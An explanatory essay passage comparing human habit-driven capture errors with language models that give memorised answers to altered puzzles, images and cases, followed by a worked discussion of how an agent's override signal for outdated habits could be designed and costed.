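A capture error also requires that the person could have done the right thing, as the driver could have found the fish store. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and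 both turn maroon. Models often failed on such trivial versions. When the researchers put the same easy logic into a new setting, such as football fans who change teams, every model did better, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. At least some of their errors therefore came from the puzzle's familiarity and not from an inability to do the reasoning.

Medical cases can also cause capture errors. *MedEinst* (2026) altered cases so that the usual diagnosis no longer fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave that diagnosis 60.9% of the time, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. Size may help less here than in the Stroop task because larger models also learn the usual answers better.

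### Walking to the car wash

In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), the familiar response competes with a goal stated in the question. Someone who wants their car cleaned asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven models, all except GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "walk", although the car has to get there too.

The experimenters varied the distance and measured log P(walk) − log P(drive), so a positive score favours walking. For an ordinary errand, such as a trip to a coffee shop, the score fell as the distance grew. For the car wash it fell in much the same way but was 2.0 to 10.1 lower throughout, depending on the model. The goal of washing the car thus made walking less likely but did not rule it out, whereas a person who thought about it would rule it out.

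This resembles the driver whose attention adds a little activation to "turn for the fish store", but not enough to override the habit. However, the driver has to remember the fish store, while the car wash is mentioned in the text the model is given. The experimenters also scored the two answers directly after a fixed cue, without letting the models reason first.

### Five-headed giraffes

Images allow a similar test in which the evidence is plainly visible. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with a normal image and one showing an unusual number of some feature, such as a giraffe with five heads. Sixteen models that accept both images and text averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these figures overstate individual accuracy because they come from the majority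 answer of 25 people per image. The models included two closed ones, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones.

When the models miscounted altered images, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Their mistakes should have varied if they were merely bad at counting. Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This suggests that recognising the animal in the picture prompts the usual answer, much as a familiar place prompts a habit.

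Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the images with something missing, but for only 22% to 36% of those with something added. The model can count an extra leg, but a missing one leaves only a gap. People face a similar problem when an old habit has become wrong but nothing they can see suggests an alternative.

### Registering a change without acting on it

Some models detect a change in an image but still give the usual answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that a model's image-processing part detects an altered number of legs, but the language part often overrides it with the memorised number. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models' internal attention to the relevant parts of the image was lower when they gave the usual number, and that artificially increasing this attention reduced the error.

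In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure in written reasoning. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits should never change. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence of growing numbers. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs, but a model dismissed that statement as a typing error.

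To separate missing a condition from ignoring it, the researchers calculated accuracy only for answers whose early reasoning had interpreted the condition correctly. On 34 altered competition problems, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, interpreted the condition correctly more often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary one (82% against 76%), but when it did, its answers were correct less often (49% against 59%). The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning makes models more likely to ignore conditions they have interpreted correctly. Another model also judged whether the interpretations were correct, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced an answer. Still, the rabbit example resembles the person who put the chain on the door while thinking that they did not want to.

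People in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment made fewer habitual errors when they had longer to prepare. For language models, the benefit of extra reasoning varies:

- Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, gave models 149 altered versions of classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 59.7%, while GPT-4o, which does not, solved 29.5%. The two models also differ in other ways.
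- Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, compared the same model with and without extended reasoning. Their altered problems included one about when two cars driving away from each other will meet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with reasoning and 27% without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% and 21%.
- In *CounterCount*, turning on thinking mode in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points.

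Telling the models what to expect did not help much either. When Yan and colleagues told models to take the wording literally, the average gap between original and altered problems narrowed only from 52 points to 47. In *CounterCount*, warning models that some images were altered improved performance by 4.3 points. Most of these results come from 2025 models or open models. Generalising from them is risky, since even Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two strong models of about the same age, performed differently.

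### One conflict after another

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) tested 13 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families for the congruency sequence effect, a drop in interference after an incongruent trial. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The two words never had a colour in common, so repetition could not explain the result.

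Twelve of the 13 models assigned a higher probability to the correct colour for an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which made no errors. Hu suspects that the task was too easy for it, although the 32-billion-parameter version also made no errors and still showed the effect.

Hu acknowledges a simpler explanation, that conflict may help the model understand the task. The model has its first answer available when it produces the second, so the first can serve as an example of what to do. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If the word is BLUE in red ink, "red" fits only naming the ink, which makes the task clearer. The model would then be learning what the task is, not increasing its control.

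Hu then looked inside one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, and found a group of features that were more active when both words were incongruent than when only the second was. Disabling these features made the model much worse at naming the second colour when the second word was incongruent, but had little effect when it was congruent.

| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word | Errors with the features disabled |
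|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The features clearly help this model override the word, but they don't behave like the conflict monitor in the 2001 theory. They are more active after an incongruent first word, as a controller would be. The comparison to a controller is also uncertain, because both words are in the image from the start, and two incongruent words contain more conflict than one. The features are also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so they probably do something more general than handle conflict.

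With these features disabled, the model still showed the sequence effect, making far fewer errors after an incongruent word than after a congruent one. Sheth and colleagues' surgical patients showed the opposite pattern, losing the adjustment but not the ability to override. The sequence effect in this model therefore does not depend on these features alone, and it may not need a separate controller, as Cipolotti and colleagues argue of language models in general.

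## How could an artificial override signal be built on these models?

Suppose an AI agent emails a sales report every Friday. Its log shows two hundred reports sent to Anna, but Anna now works for a competitor, and last month a manager told the agent to send the report to Ben instead. Sending it to Anna is now an outdated habit. To detect this, an engineer needs an override signal, a measured quantity that determines when the agent reconsiders its default action. The engineer has to choose which actions to compare, how to measure the conflict between them, how long the signal lasts and what it triggers.

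### Which actions to compare

*Frustrative nonreward*, a review of research on missing rewards, distinguishes conflict between two stimuli, between a stimulus and a response, and between two responses. Results from the flanker task give some reason to compare responses, because people felt a stronger urge to make a mistake when the letters called for different keys. For the agent, this means comparing whole actions rather than wordings. A language model may give separate probabilities to "email Anna" and "send Anna the file", even though these are the same action.

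The analogy is weaker for deciding which actions are incompatible. In Botvinick and colleagues' networks, inhibitory links already contain that information. The agent could email both Anna and Ben, but the actions conflict only because Anna should no longer see the figures. The engineer has to supply that fact or find a way for the agent to learn it.

The override signal also requires an alternative to compare with the habitual action. If the engineer asks the model for five possible actions and it draws them all from the log, all five may involve Anna. To avoid this, the engineer could generate one action from habit and another from the current goal, much as schemas in Norman and Shallice's model gain activation from both the situation and the person's intentions.

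Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, do this for simulated people in 3D rooms. One part of their system, GEMS, retrieves habits that match the surroundings, drawing on a collection of 571. Another part uses a language model to propose actions that serve the goal and predict their results. An arbiter then gives each action a total:

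*U* = *w*_G *Q* + *w*_H *H*

*Q* is how well the action serves the goal, *H* is the strength of the habit, and the two weights add up to 1. Stress, tiredness and mental load increase the weight on habit. With invented scores and equal weights, "send to Anna" might get 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and "send to Ben" 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The arbiter would choose "send to Anna", although its score for the goal is only 0.1.

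GEMS has both of the candidate actions a conflict monitor would need, but it never measures how much they differ. This suits its purpose of imitating people, including their habits. In studies with 94 participants, it produced more believable behaviour than earlier systems. An engineer who wanted to prevent slips could keep the two sources of actions and add a monitor before the arbiter.

### How to measure disagreement

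Because a language model's probabilities always add up to 1, they show how evenly matched the candidate actions are, but not how strongly the situation supports each one. The table therefore assumes that the engineer has instead scored each action separately from 0 to 1. It compares energy, the measure Botvinick's group used, with Berlyne's older measure, which multiplies entropy by average activation. The two actions inhibit each other with a strength of −1, and energy counts the pair twice, as in the original formula.

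| Scores of the two actions | Energy | Entropy (bits) | Berlyne's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Entropy alone can't distinguish two strong candidates from two weak ones. Energy and Berlyne's measure both can, but only Berlyne's measure drops when idle candidates are added. If the engineer adds eight actions with a score of 0 to the top row, the average score falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and so does Berlyne's measure, while energy stays at 1.28. With energy, the engineer can also set the link between two compatible actions to zero so they don't count as conflict.

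These are practical reasons to prefer energy. The psychological evidence does not favour either measure.

Uncertainty within one part of a system also differs from disagreement between two parts. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* describes a robot in which a habit-like expert and a planning expert each propose an action. A controller chooses between them using each expert's entropy and the amount of computation it requires. Suppose the habit expert assigns a 95% probability to "left" and the planner assigns 95% to "right". Each has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, although they disagree almost completely. Averaging their probabilities before calculating entropy gives 50% for each direction and an entropy of 1 bit, which reveals the disagreement.

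An engineer could look for conflict in a model's internal activations instead of scoring actions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compared prompts that contained a conflict with matched prompts that did not. For most types of conflict, activations in the middle and later layers separated the two with an AUC above 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would give 0.5.

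Such a reading may still miss the email to Anna. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes objective conflict, which exists within the input or between the input and what the model has learned, from effective conflict, which is active in the model's internal state as it reasons. The manager's instruction may contradict the log without that conflict being active when the agent fills in the address.

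### How long the signal should last

The congruency sequence effect supports carrying some control over to the next decision. Botvinick and colleagues set the amount with a constant, λ, but they fitted it separately to each task, so an engineer can use their rule but has no standard value for λ. At 0.95, the highest value they used, the extra control takes about 14 trials to fall by half. The sequence effect is much smaller when the task changes, which is a reason to reset the signal when the agent switches tasks.

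In a Stroop experiment, the next trial comes within seconds and needs the same kind of control, but the agent may make hundreds of unrelated decisions between one Friday and the next. Even at λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the extra control would remain after 100 decisions. A note such as "sales reports go to Ben", which the agent retrieves whenever it prepares the report, would work better. Egner's proposal that people associate a state of attention with particular situations offers some support for this. But the note can become outdated if Ben leaves too.

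### What the signal should trigger

Strengthening the task bias is the response closest to the 2001 theory. The engineer could repeat the manager's instruction just before the agent acts, or increase the model's internal attention to it. Alzahrani and colleagues reduced counting errors by increasing attention to the relevant parts of an image. In a Stroop experiment, however, the instructions are always right. If the message about Ben were a forgery, the habit would be the better response, and strengthening the new instruction would cause the leak it was meant to prevent. A conflict signal alone isn't enough to decide whether to trust the habit or the new instruction.

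The signal could also slow the agent down. People become slower and more accurate after errors, and *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* notes that they typically spend longer on high-conflict trials and become more accurate with time. But a person's brain keeps processing the stimulus during a delay, while a program that only waits computes nothing new, so the agent has to use the time for more computation. More computation did not reliably help the models that were given altered puzzles. A delay may still be useful if it gives a person time to object.

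Soar, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, provides a precedent for fresh deliberation. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that when Soar can't choose between two operators, it opens a subproblem to settle the choice, returns the answer to the original problem and stores the solution as a new rule. Soar can apply that rule the next time without deliberating, but the rule is then a habit that may later become outdated.

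Deliberation may also fail to change the action. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes research on reasoning which found that people often detect a conflict between an intuitive answer and the correct one but still give the intuitive answer. An engineer therefore has to test both whether the signal appears at the right time and whether it changes what the agent does.

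STARS, a recent system described in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), uses a signal that takes little compute to trigger further checks. It monitors how far a reasoning model's internal state moves from one word fragment to the next. Lee, Kim and Lee examined 151 sudden jumps by hand and found that 72.8% were harmless, such as the start of a calculation, so STARS also checks whether the state has reversed direction and whether it has returned to the site of an earlier reversal. It then inserts a sentence that prompts the model either to re-examine its new direction or to break out of a loop. In tests on three small open models, STARS improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning. The harmless jumps illustrate why a raw signal usually needs a second test, although STARS does not come from the psychological theories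 and a jump in internal state is not the same as competition between actions.

### A robot with a supervisory system

In 2004, researchers in Britain used Norman and Shallice's model to design a controller for a simulated robot. The controller was a neural network of about 700 units. The robot had to find food, pick it up and carry it home. It had two sonar sensors, eight smell sensors, two drive wheels and a gripper. Contention scheduling selected among behaviours such as "orient to food" and "orient to home".

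The researchers built two parts of the supervisory attentional system (SAS). A monitor compared the robot's current behaviour with the intended one, and a modulator then strengthened the intended behaviour and weakened the others. The modulator could only bias the competition between behaviours, so that it would not override an urgent response such as avoiding a collision. The researchers did not build the part of the SAS that makes plans, and instead stored the intended sequence in the robot's working memory.

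They then introduced more food while the robot was carrying its first piece home. The new food triggered "orient to food", which contention scheduling selected. The monitor detected that this was not the intended behaviour, and the modulator suppressed it after the wheels had responded for less than a tenth of a second. When the researchers blocked the modulator's output, the robot turned towards the new food, much as patients with utilization behaviour pick up objects they don't need.

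In another test, the monitor could register a wrong behaviour only once the robot had begun to perform it. When the modulator suppressed "orient to food", the monitor no longer registered a problem, so the suppression stopped and the behaviour returned. The robot kept stopping and starting between food and home. Suppression therefore has to last as long as the unwanted behaviour remains active, even when the robot isn't visibly performing it.

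These tests show that the supervisory component helped the robot, at least in a few demonstrations of one task. The component compared the robot's behaviour with a stored intention and did not measure conflict between responses. Because the researchers had stored that intention reliably in advance, the robot avoided the driver's problem of forgetting the fish store.

### Language models with a monitor

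*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) addresses a weakness that resembles an action slip. Language models often planned routes between unconnected rooms, even though they could identify the same routes as impossible when asked separately. The paper's system divides planning among several copies of GPT-4. One copy proposes actions, and another, the Monitor, checks each proposal against the rules and returns invalid ones with feedback. Other copies set subgoals, predict results and evaluate them.

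The researchers then removed parts of the planner one at a time and tested it on the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. Without the Monitor, 31% of the planner's moves were invalid, compared with none when they removed other parts. It also solved significantly fewer problems. This is the clearest evidence that a monitoring component helps a language model.

Mondal and colleagues liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), and the later journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, lists conflict monitoring among the brain processes the architecture imitates. But the Monitor does not measure how strongly two moves compete, and it would reject an illegal move even if the model had considered no other. This makes it more like Norman's comparison of action with intention than like conflict monitoring. It may also be better than a conflict monitor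 at catching a habit that has no competing response, provided that someone has stated the rule the habit breaks.

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2001 conflict theory. Its agent stores factual and emotional memories separately. A language model is the controller and combines these memories with the agent's personality, relationships and current feelings before the agent speaks or acts. The paper describes the controller as inspired by the ACC only in its function. The controller receives the competing pressures as text and does not calculate a level of conflict.

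The three test scenarios were a family argument about an unpaid bill, criticism at work and a friend's betrayal. For each, the researchers had marked 10 of 36 emotional memories as critical. The full system first selected the 30 memories most relevant to the situation, then kept the 10 with the highest emotional importance. On average, it retrieved 9.3 of the 10 critical memories. A version that ranked emotional memories only by relevance retrieved 5.0, and one that combined both stores retrieved 6.7.

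This result is weaker than it looks because, in the family scenario, the researchers had given every critical memory an importance of at least 0.82 and every other memory 0.78 or less. Ranking by importance was therefore almost certain to select the critical ones. Five people also rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.62 and 4.60 for the other two versions, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three versions used the same controller, so the experiment did not test whether conflict-aware control helps.

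Another system bases its confidence judgments on the ACC. Luo and Jho (2026), in *Predictive metacognition*, trained two small language models to estimate whether their answers were correct. The system first estimates confidence from how widely the model's attention is spread, which takes little compute. If that confidence is below 0.3, a small additional network makes a better estimate. An override signal could likewise run a quick check on every decision and a check that takes more compute on a few.

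For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.252 to 0.224. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced it to 0.107 but worsened another measure of calibration. The researchers compared the trained model with the original and with a specially prompted version, but did not test the two-stage monitor separately. Low confidence also differs from conflict, and an agent may be highly confident in an outdated habit.

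*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that arbitrates between habit-like and planned control according to how reliable each has been, as measured by prediction errors. In simulations, agents that learned to use radio signals as cues adapted faster than agents without them. This result supports using the cues but isn't evidence for the arbitration. A prediction error could also come too late. In the sales report example, a complaint from the manager would give the agent a reason to distrust its habit, but only after Anna had the figures.

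### What the signal is worth

Even an accurate signal is worth using only if the harm from the errors it prevents outweighs the time and effort spent on the checks it causes. The expected value of control describes the same trade-off. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are outdated habits. The signal flags 12 of those 20 and 49 (5%) of the other 980. The agent therefore makes 61 checks and finds an error in only about one in five.

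If each check adds 1 to the total loss and always corrects any error, and each missed habit adds 40, then 61 checks and 8 missed habits give a loss of 61 + 8 × 40 = 381. With no signal, the 20 errors give a loss of 800. Checking every decision would prevent all the errors but give a loss of 1,000.

The saving depends on what happens during a check. If checks correct only half of the flagged errors, 14 errors remain in all, and the total rises to 61 + 14 × 40 = 621. If checks correct every flagged error, but one in ten of the 49 unnecessary checks replaces a right action with a wrong one, the new errors add about 196 and raise the original total to 577.

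The saving shrinks much further if some outdated habits are silent, meaning that they produce no conflict because no rival action is active. Suppose the signal flags 60% of the outdated habits that have an active rival and none of the silent ones. If 10 of the 20 outdated habits are silent, it flags 6, and if 17 are silent, it flags about 2. In both cases it still raises 49 false alarms.

| Outdated habits flagged | Checks | Cost of missed habits | Total |
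|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61 | 320 | 381 |
| 6 | 55 | 560 | 615 |
| 2 | 51 | 720 | 771 |
| 1 | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| 0 | 49 | 800 | 849 |

With two habits flagged, the signal saves only 29. With one or none, the agent would do better without it.

Making the signal more sensitive would not help, because a silent habit looks like any other easy decision. Checking a randomly chosen decision has a 2% chance of preventing a loss of 40, so each check prevents an average loss of 0.8 but adds a loss of 1. If an error caused a loss of 100, the same check would prevent an average loss of 2. The agent would then do best to check everything, for a total loss of 1,000, compared with 1,851 if it relied on a signal that flagged only two habits.

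A more efficient option is to add checks that don't depend on conflict. Ziegler, Chelian and colleagues (2014) combined two signals in a brain model whose ACC measures both conflict and surprise. An engineer could also schedule checks for moments when habits are likely to be outdated, much as a person might plan to think of the fish store when passing the petrol station. Suppose the agent whose signal flags two habits also checks 30 decisions affected by recent changes in its instructions, and these include 10 of the silent habits. The extra checks add 30 to the total but save 400, reducing it from 771 to 401.

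The manager's message about Ben could trigger such a check on the next sales report, even if nothing that Friday produced a conflict. If nobody had told the agent that Anna had left, its instructions would not have changed, so no such change could trigger a check.
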